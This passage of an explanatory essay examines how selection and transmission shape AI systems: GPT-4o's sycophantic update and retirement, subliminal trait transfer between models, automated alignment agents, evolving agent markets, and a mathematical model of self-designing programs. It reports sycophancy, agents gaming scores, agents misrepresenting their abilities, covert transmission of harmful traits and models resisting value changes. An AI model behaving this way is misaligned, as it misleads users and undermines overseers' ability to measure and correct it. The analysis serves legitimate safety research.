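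AI also differs from aviation because a model can harm people in ways that they enjoy or don't notice, whereas passengers hate plane crashes and everyone hears about them. Competition makes products safer when buyers can see the danger and dislike it, but may make them less safe when the harmful version is more pleasant to use.

A system that understood how people were selecting it might deceive them by hiding the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

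Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would have "gone feral" if they began to copy themselves without human supervision and to compete for computing power and money. Selection could then produce the selfish agents that Hendrycks describes, and such agents might resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. That would make the danger less Darwinian, but there is no reason to think the systems' plans would suit people.

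The collaboration made Friederich less worried that evolution would produce selfish AI, though he still fears other disasters, and led Boudry to take the evolutionary scenario more seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, both in nature and in computers. He has less confidence in the rival argument from "instrumental convergence", which holds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. That argument does not involve selection, so a successful reply to Hendrycks does not refute it.

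Boudry and Friederich have the better case on selfish drives, as long as people decide which systems get made. Hendrycks has not shown that ordinary commercial competition rewards a wish to dominate. But he also made a more modest claim, that competition will reward systems for seeming useful even when they are not. He pointed out that people who train a model by approving its answers end up rewarding it for saying what they already believe, which could produce "yes men", and two years later OpenAI released a model that behaved this way.

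### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of what followed, says that OpenAI wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The company aimed for a model that was useful, supportive and respectful of different values. With a revised Model Spec, dated 12 February 2025, OpenAI had in effect already told the model's trainers to avoid sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them to please them.

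Training still produced a sycophantic model. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea and that users had found it supporting delusions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

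Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

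The two are equal when 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.4*w*, or *w* = 1/3. Training makes honesty more likely when *w* is below 1/3 and flattery more likely when it is above. If *w* starts at 0.25, one change that adds 0.05 leaves honesty ahead, but two such changes raise *w* to 0.35 and put flattery ahead. This can happen even if no one wants a flatterer and the Model Spec doesn't change.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks included no specific test for it. The company went with the automated and A/B test results over the expert testers'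 impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication assumes that selectors can observe the traits they care about. Belyaev's staff could, because they wanted tame foxes and tested them directly for tameness. OpenAI wanted honesty, among other things, but measured human approval. Selectors who can't observe the traits they want will select for whatever they can observe, and the result may satisfy none of them.

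Users' ratings and test results favoured the new model, yet a public outcry followed within days of its release. Some of the people who complained may not have been among those who had approved, but the same person can also enjoy a compliment and be alarmed a week later by the advice that came with it. OpenAI concluded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

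In the Price equation, nearly all of this counts as transmission, because OpenAI made a successor that differed from the previous version and released it to users. The difference came only partly from the designers' intentions. By training on users' ratings, OpenAI had partly adopted a policy of giving successors whatever behaviour users rewarded most. Under this policy, popular traits can spread without any company losing customers or going out of business, because companies respond to the pressure in advance. Hendrycks is right that competition can shape AI systems against their makers' wishes, but here it did so through a training signal that OpenAI had chosen and could remove.

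By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff were convinced that something was wrong with the new model. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The next day they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The default model's character had changed and changed back in less than a week for the some 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, whereas the foxes took about 30 generations to become mostly tame.

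OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its pre-release process and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It acknowledged that stating its goals in the Model Spec was not enough without strong tests of whether models met them. A company can quickly revise the values it intends its models to have, but it has to test for a particular value to learn how faithfully it has passed that value on.

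### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The restored version of GPT-4o remained the default until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought the old model back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users, who were paying customers, also objected to losing the choice, and some compared the company to a tyrannical parent.

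These posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the average user. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much larger set of 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but these also came only from people who had used the protesters' hashtag. The studies show why some people fought for GPT-4o, but not how many felt the same way.

Hendrycks warned in 2023 that people who rely on AI companions for their emotional needs would resist switching them off, even if the systems became dangerous. The protests fit that prediction well. GPT-4o gained six months because of how it made some users feel, so its warmth increased its fitness. This could happen without the model wanting to survive, and these studies contain no evidence that it influenced users in order to survive. It was selfish at most in Hendrycks's broad sense, which covers any system whose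 behaviour helps it persist, whether or not it aims to.

Later events fit Boudry and Friederich's account better. OpenAI kept control over where and how people could use the model. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. GPT-4o was popular with some users, but Wu also records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "an insufficiently aligned model" on social media and hoped that it would die soon.

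On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure probably understates how many people liked it, because GPT-5 and its successors had become the default and most people never change a default. It also shows how much a model's success depends on its owner's decisions. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, GPT-4o's fitness depended only partly on its intrinsic character.

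Some users tried to escape that control by building substitutes for GPT-4o before its retirement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI had not published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so these users could imitate GPT-4o but not copy it. If OpenAI had released the weights, as some companies do, users could have run the model for as long as they liked. People would still have chosen which models survived, but no single company could have chosen for everyone.

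The retirement did not immediately affect software developers, who could use OpenAI's models through a separate service. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the continually updated version of GPT-4o from that service on 17 February. The newest version still available there was a fixed one from November 2024, which was older than the version people had protested to save.

Some of what users had liked about GPT-4o survived in its successors. OpenAI said that their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. But according to Wu, when OpenAI discussed improvements to ChatGPT's safety, it said that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. It is uncertain whether a company can keep the warmth without the reliance, since the warmth is presumably part of what people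 come to rely on.

OpenAI's customers had thus influenced which traits it passed on, but they could not keep the model that had them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also withdrew a newer model, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

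## Experiments in which one AI model shapes another

OpenAI trains new models partly on responses that older models wrote, so they already have some influence over their successors. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of influence, both when one model changes another by accident and when people instruct it to.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and repeated it with small open models. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, then discard any answer that contains anything else. They train a "student", which starts from the same model but never sees the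 instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

The effect can be large. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After Nief and colleagues trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its standard system prompt and 97.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. But a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and the experiment failed with Meta's Llama 3.1.

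Nief and colleagues obtained these results with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of training. A model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The user chooses the rank *r*, which is the width of the thin matrices, and α, which scales the change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, training all of it means adjusting 16 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together contain only 64,000.

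The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves at different ranks, with the same system prompt in training and testing.

| System prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the model Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Calls the model Claude | 46.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 56.5% | 14.4% |
| Gibberish | 8.8% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

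Transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the prompt changed between training and testing. A student trained under the Qwen prompt mentioned wolves in at most about 13% of its answers once the researchers removed that prompt. Someone who tested the student without the prompt could easily miss the trait.

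In one of several overlapping explanations, Zur and colleagues suggested that some words and numbers are entangled, so that making a model more likely to produce one also makes it more likely to produce another. For example, a single internal quantity might affect both a model's liking for owls and how often it writes 7 rather than 3. An instruction to love owls might then raise its share of 7s from 50% to 52%. A student that learns to write 52% 7s may do so by raising the same quantity, which would also increase its liking for owls. A student with more room to adjust could match the numbers in some other way, which may be why the effect fades at high ranks.

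Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the places in a sequence where teacher and student would predict different numbers. The effect vanished when they left those places out of training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gives another account, in which the teacher's instruction acts as a push in a single direction inside the model, and training gives the student the same push. Nief and colleagues likewise found that one direction accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64. One group reported that the effect requires adaptive optimisers, a common class of training algorithms, but another produced it without them.

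If entanglement is the cause, a student from a different model family should learn little, because its 7s might be linked to trains rather than owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. But Draganov and colleagues found that traits can cross between different models if the teacher is asked about a broad enough range of subjects. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats both findings as cases of "covert influence", in which a student picks up a bias from data that shows little or no trace of it to a human reader or a language-model judge. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the result to models that process images, and finds that the effect grows as the student trains on more of the teacher's data. Studies cited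 in *Subliminal Steering* found that harmful tendencies can also spread this way.

In Price equation terms, this is unintended transmission. Each teacher has one student, so there is no selection. Under the standard prompt, the share of wolf answers rose 41.5 percentage points above the untrained model's in one step. That is nearly as much as in the earlier worked example of deliberate conversion, although here only the experimenters chose anything about the student's taste in animals.

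A teacher can even influence a student without writing anything. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers use a biased teacher to score existing training examples and keep those that agree with it most. Despite its name, this method is also transmission, because the selection is among training examples and no model leaves more successors than another.

A company could therefore pass on a model's flaw without anyone seeing it in the data. It is unclear how likely this is for a commercial model. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of training settings and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but they trained those models through an OpenAI service whose methods the company does not disclose, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies.

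### Automated alignment researchers

AI models can also change other models on purpose. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and other faults in language models with little human help. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a larger test, carried out in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It covered ten faults:

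| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it "knows" to be false |
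| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and five of them worked on a failure in parallel. Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and data, and spent about 30 minutes training the target model. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The targets were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far weaker than Claude.

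On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The program combined the tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises poor results on any one test more than an ordinary average does. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

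For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents mostly used established techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from an earlier paper.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outperformed theirs on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

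The contest favored the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many methods cheaply, since each agent cost about $4 an hour and the humans were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

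The agents' methods also had an unwanted effect. Scores on a test of how precisely a model follows instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be due to chance, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times.

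Apart from such side effects, this was intended transmission, with people and AI dividing the designer's job. People decided which behaviours were failures and how to measure them, and the agents decided how to remove them. The search for training methods also met Lewontin's conditions for selection, because methods varied and agents could see which ones scored best and extend their code. The people who wrote the scoring rule decided what that selection favoured.

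Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases an agent re-ran the same method to try for a better score by chance. Other agents copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a banned plan. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

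They also banned training data that came from the agents or from any stronger model, to make sure improvements came from the method. The rule also blocks the most obvious route for subliminal learning from agent to target. It may not block every route, because a model can pass on a bias by choosing among existing examples.

In the experiment closest to a model designing its own successor, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

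That is impressive for so few examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimised specifically for this audit, while Anthropic's training had many other aims. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Other experiments give some evidence that models may resist changes to their values, which would make any designer's work harder.

### How much of the design work AI does

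Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) stated in April that the most advanced AI models were already helping to develop their successors. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* quantified this contribution with a prototype R&D Automation Index, based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

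Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. A model that overrated its own kind of work would inflate the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

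METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

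Neither the index nor METR's estimate measures who decides what the next model should value. Claude could lead nearly all of Anthropic's research while people still wrote the constitution and decided which model to release.

People would then depend on AI to tell them whether the work was sound, and to some extent they already do. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and only about 50 reached a person.

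### Generations of language-model agents

No experiment has yet shown AI systems choosing their successors' values over many generations. The closest experiments run for several generations, but they change only agents' instructions or strategies, not the underlying model.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early example, a donor game in which players can give up some of their resources so that another player gains more, and players known to be generous may later receive help. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design and results. In each of ten generations, the better-performing half of the agents survived, and new agents received advice from the survivors before writing their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those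 built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

These models are now old, and every population consisted of copies of a single model. The experiment also combined selection, in which the top half survived, with transmission, in which newcomers interpreted the survivors' advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that it could not separate the two. Claude's cooperative agents may have earned more and passed their advice to more newcomers, or Claude may have tended to write more generous strategies whatever advice it received.

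Content can change without any selection, as it did in the transmission chains that Nettle described. Researchers who study culture call a form an attractor if copies drift towards it from different starting points. In 2024, Perez and colleagues repeatedly passed stories through networks of language models, with no selection. To measure how much of a change is due to such drift, an experiment needs a control group in which every agent has the same chance of leaving successors.

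Pilgrim and colleagues put 20 agents in a simulated market where each had to solve one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Agents that went bankrupt were removed, and a language model wrote each replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

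In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent with accuracy *a* gained 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round on average, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other market, wrong answers were free, but each token of output (roughly a short word or part of one) cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In the control group, two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round, and the parents of their replacements were also chosen at random.

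| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per task, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Control, no selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise in the control group was large, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It suggests that when Claude rewrites a prompt repeatedly, the instructions tend to shift toward more careful work. Part of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from transmission. How much is uncertain, because the control group replaced agents more than twice as often and its prompts were rewritten more.

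In the second market, selection and transmission probably had opposite effects, as they did among Nettle's virtuoso singers, but this time selection had the larger effect. Agents replaced one another about as often as in the control group, but ended 57 points less accurate. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

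Accuracy fell in that market, though no rule penalised it, because the model solves arithmetic better when it writes out its working. Selecting for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones. The agents did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicted, since the agents kept their own costs low while giving useless answers. The result supports his broad sense of "selfish" but is not evidence of a drive to dominate. The market was also artificial, because few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. A similar fall in accuracy could happen more easily in work that customers can't check.

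Pilgrim and colleagues removed any designer who could look ahead. They describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid against one another for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. The change came through transmission rather than selection, because no agent died out or multiplied. Each agent designed its own next version, and competition influenced what it wrote.

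## A mathematical model of AI systems that design their successors

Under particular assumptions, mathematics can show what would happen over many more generations than experiments with AI agents have covered. Kenneth Harris's model, published in April 2026, describes AI programs that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each program gets. People therefore select among the programs as Belyaev selected among his foxes, except that the programs' successors vary by design rather than at random.

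### A tree of possible programs

The model starts with one program, the root. The root can design various successors, each of those can design more, and so on without end, so the possible programs form an infinite tree. Each program *n* has a fixed way of designing: Qₘₙ is the probability that a successor of *n* is program *m*. People control fₙ, the fitness of program *n*, which is the factor by which they let its computing power grow before it passes to the successors. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program *n* running in generation *t*, then

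yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

A program's share of the population is its amount divided by the total. The total grows each generation by a factor equal to the population's average fitness.

A program's values matter only if they affect how much computing power people give it or what kind of successors it designs, because the equation has no separate term for values.

In biological evolution, a later mutation can undo an earlier one, but a lineage in Harris's tree can never return to an earlier program. Even an exact copy counts as a new program, one step further from the root, and may have different successors from the original.

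### Why average fitness can fall

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, so it is never negative. Average fitness can therefore fall only if the transmission term is negative. Fisher's theorem sets that term to zero, but Harris's model allows it to be nonzero.

Suppose every program designs successors half as fit as itself. Average fitness then halves in each generation and approaches zero. Selection cannot prevent this decline, because all the programs in a generation are equally fit. A program might design less fit successors because people reward it for skills unrelated to design, or because it designs them to do something that people don't reward.

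Average fitness can also fall when programs differ. Let program P have fitness 3, while all its descendants have fitness 1. Program Q and all its descendants have fitness 2. If the population starts with one unit of each, it develops as follows.

| Generation | Amount of P's lineage | Amount of Q's lineage | P's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 1.4 |
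| 2 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 0.3% | 2.0 |

In the first generation, selection raises average fitness by 0.1, because P outgrows Q. Transmission lowers it by 1.2, because P's successors are much less fit than P. Average fitness then rises to 2, still below its starting value.

### The lineage exponent

P is the fitter program, but Q has the more successful lineage. To measure this kind of success, Harris starts with one unit of program *n* and lets Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations. The *lineage exponent* is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run:

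gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Q's lineage doubles every generation, so its exponent is 2. P's lineage stays at 3 units after the first generation. The tenth root of 3 is 1.12 and the hundredth root is 1.01. These roots approach 1 as the generations increase, so P's exponent is 1 despite its growth in the first generation.

A program's fitness can be higher than its parent's, but its lineage exponent can't. Every descendant of *m* is also a descendant of *m*'s ancestor *n*, so the ancestor's lineage is at least as large as the part that runs through *m*. If *m* appears *k* generations after *n*, and one unit of *n* produces an amount *c* of it, then

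Zₙ(t + k) ≥ c Zₘ(t)

Even if the constant *c* is tiny, it hardly affects the long-run growth rate. If *c* is 0.001, its tenth root is 0.50, its hundredth root is 0.93 and its thousandth root is 0.993. The ancestor's exponent is therefore at least as high as the descendant's. A program's exponent already includes the best future it could lead to, and most of its descendants fall short of that.

Harris calls the result winnowing. In one example, every program makes two kinds of successor in equal amounts, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The root has fitness 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and each later step is half the size of the one before. Fitness can approach 2 in the upper branch but cannot exceed 1 in the lower branch. In this tree, a program's exponent equals the ceiling on its descendants' fitness, and any step down, even a late and small one, lowers that ceiling. Every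 lineage that begins with a step down therefore shrinks to a negligible share, leaving only the line that improved at every step.

Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth never settles. This happens if fitness switches between 1 and 2 in stretches so long that each one outweighs all the earlier ones combined. For these lineages, Harris uses upper and lower exponents, which are the highest and lowest rates that average growth keeps returning to. A lineage takes over if its lower exponent is greater than the upper exponent of the rest of the population.

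Biologists know a related effect as "survival of the flattest". In an appendix, Harris considers organisms whose fitness peaks at f₀ for an ideal combination of *d* traits and falls away from it in a bell curve with variance s². Mutation adds random variation σ² to each trait in every generation. The population spreads out around the peak with variance *c* and grows by a factor λ:

c = (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²)) / 2

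λ = f₀ (s² / (s² + c))^(d/2)

With two traits and σ² = 1, a narrow peak with height 3 and s² = 2 gives *c* = 2 and λ = 1.5, while a broad peak with height 2.4 and s² = 12 gives *c* = 4 and λ = 1.8. The broad peak wins although its best organisms are less fit, because fewer of their offspring have low fitness. An AI program skilled at designing its successors doesn't need a broad peak to get this benefit, because it can avoid bad designs.

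Selection in this model favours programs that are good at designing successors over programs that are only fit in their own right. A program that spent some of its computing power on testing its designs might lose ground to its rivals at first but later overtake them. Its other values would spread with it, whatever they were. But this happens only in the long run, and only if people keep the slower lineage going in the meantime. A company that ran P and Q for one generation and kept only the larger lineage would keep P's.

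### Evidence from coding agents

Software agents that edit their own code allow a small test of the idea that fitness and skill at design can differ. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one such system, named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The working version uses test results instead of proofs. It starts from one coding agent, keeps an archive of the agents it produces, and repeatedly picks some of them to modify themselves. An agent enters the archive only if its code compiles and it can still edit code, because otherwise it could not produce descendants.

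Systems like this usually choose parents by their scores on programming tests, assuming that a better programmer will also make better modifications. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that these two abilities often don't match. Its method rates an agent by the combined test scores of its descendants, a practical measure related to Harris's exponent. On two programming benchmarks, this method produced better agents than earlier methods did and used less computing time.

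In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents designed algorithms for training other models. One round kept three algorithms, which scored 49.2, 46.5 and 44.4. The algorithm that scored 44.4 later led to one that scored 50.7, while the best descendant of the algorithm that scored 49.2 reached only 48.2. This round was chosen as an illustration. Over the whole project, later descendants could be traced for 62 retained parents, and 43 of those parents had a descendant that outscored them.

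Judging a lineage by its descendants can also mislead. On one task, an agent described in *Organon* (2026) rated each lineage by its own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. As a result, a parent with a score of 1.13× outranked a candidate with a score of 2.85×, which led to the two worst results of the batch. The agent then cut the weight it gave to offspring to 5%. One child is a small sample of a lineage, and the true exponent depends on infinitely many generations, so anyone who selects for it has to guess.

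Selection among lineages also requires that they differ in how they design their successors. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handmade procedure to produce the instructions for self-improvement. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite the procedure as well as the code it acts on, so they are closer to Harris's programs.

### Preservation and locking

Harris looked for conditions that stop average fitness from collapsing, and found a weak one and a strong one. The weak one, *η-preservation*, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. In symbols, for every program *n*,

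Σ Qₘₙ ≥ η, summed over all *m* with fₘ ≥ fₙ

A program can meet this condition by proposing a copy of itself as one of its successors. Harris proves that under η-preservation, the population's long-run average growth, measured as a geometric mean, is at least ηf*, where f* is the highest fitness that descendants of the root can reach or approach.

The lower bound ηf* can be very low. Suppose the best possible program has fitness 2 but designs poorly, so that 10% of its successors are copies of itself and 90% don't work at all. The copies design just as badly, so 90% of every later generation doesn't work and average fitness stays at 0.2, which is exactly ηf*. In other trees that meet the condition, average fitness rises and falls forever.

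The strong condition, *η-locking*, deals with bad designers by taking the design work away from some of their copies. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. If rₙ is the first locked copy of *n*, then

Q(rₙ, n) ≥ η

and each later copy in that line has fitness fₙ and produces the next copy with probability 1. If the 10% of copies in the example are locked, one unit of the original leaves 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of failures. The failures leave no successors, so in the next generation every program is a locked copy with fitness 2.

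Harris's main theorem is that in every tree with η-locking where f* is finite and greater than zero, average fitness converges to f* and the share of programs with fitness close to f* approaches 100%. The proof uses a threshold *a* just below f* and considers the group of locked copies with fitness above *a*. These programs produce only copies of themselves, so the group can't lose members to the rest of the population, and at least one line in it grows by a factor of more than *a* per generation. Programs outside the group either have fitness of at most *a* or send a fraction η of their successors into it. If *a* is above (1 − η)f*, the population outside the group grows by a factor of at most *a* per generation, so the group's share of the whole population approaches 100%.

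The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. If the best program has fitness 2 and its nearest rival 1.9, the better one needs about 86 generations to go from 10% of the population to 90%, much like the selection-only case in the first worked example. The maximum also covers only programs that this particular root's descendants would ever design, so better programs may be possible.

Locked copies therefore make up almost the whole population in the end. If some program reaches f*, change effectively stops, because nearly every running program is a copy that will only copy itself. If f* can only be approached, slightly better locked lines may keep replacing older ones, by smaller and smaller margins. In either case, selection does not favor one program over another that is equally fit. Two locked lines with maximal fitness could have quite different values, and their relative shares would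 stay constant.

Keeping old versions is a sensible precaution. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within a day because it had kept that version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves a similar purpose. But η-locking assumes that a program can make a copy that will never change, and that checking this takes no resources.

The theorem also fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may then grow so fast that it vastly outnumbers all the locked copies made before it, while most of its successors fail. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of the population can have zero fitness at a given time even as average fitness grows without limit. Harris doesn't know whether average fitness can also keep returning to low levels in such cases. In practice, people could limit fitness, for instance by allocating computing power in proportion to a test score that can't exceed 100%.

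### Capability and deception

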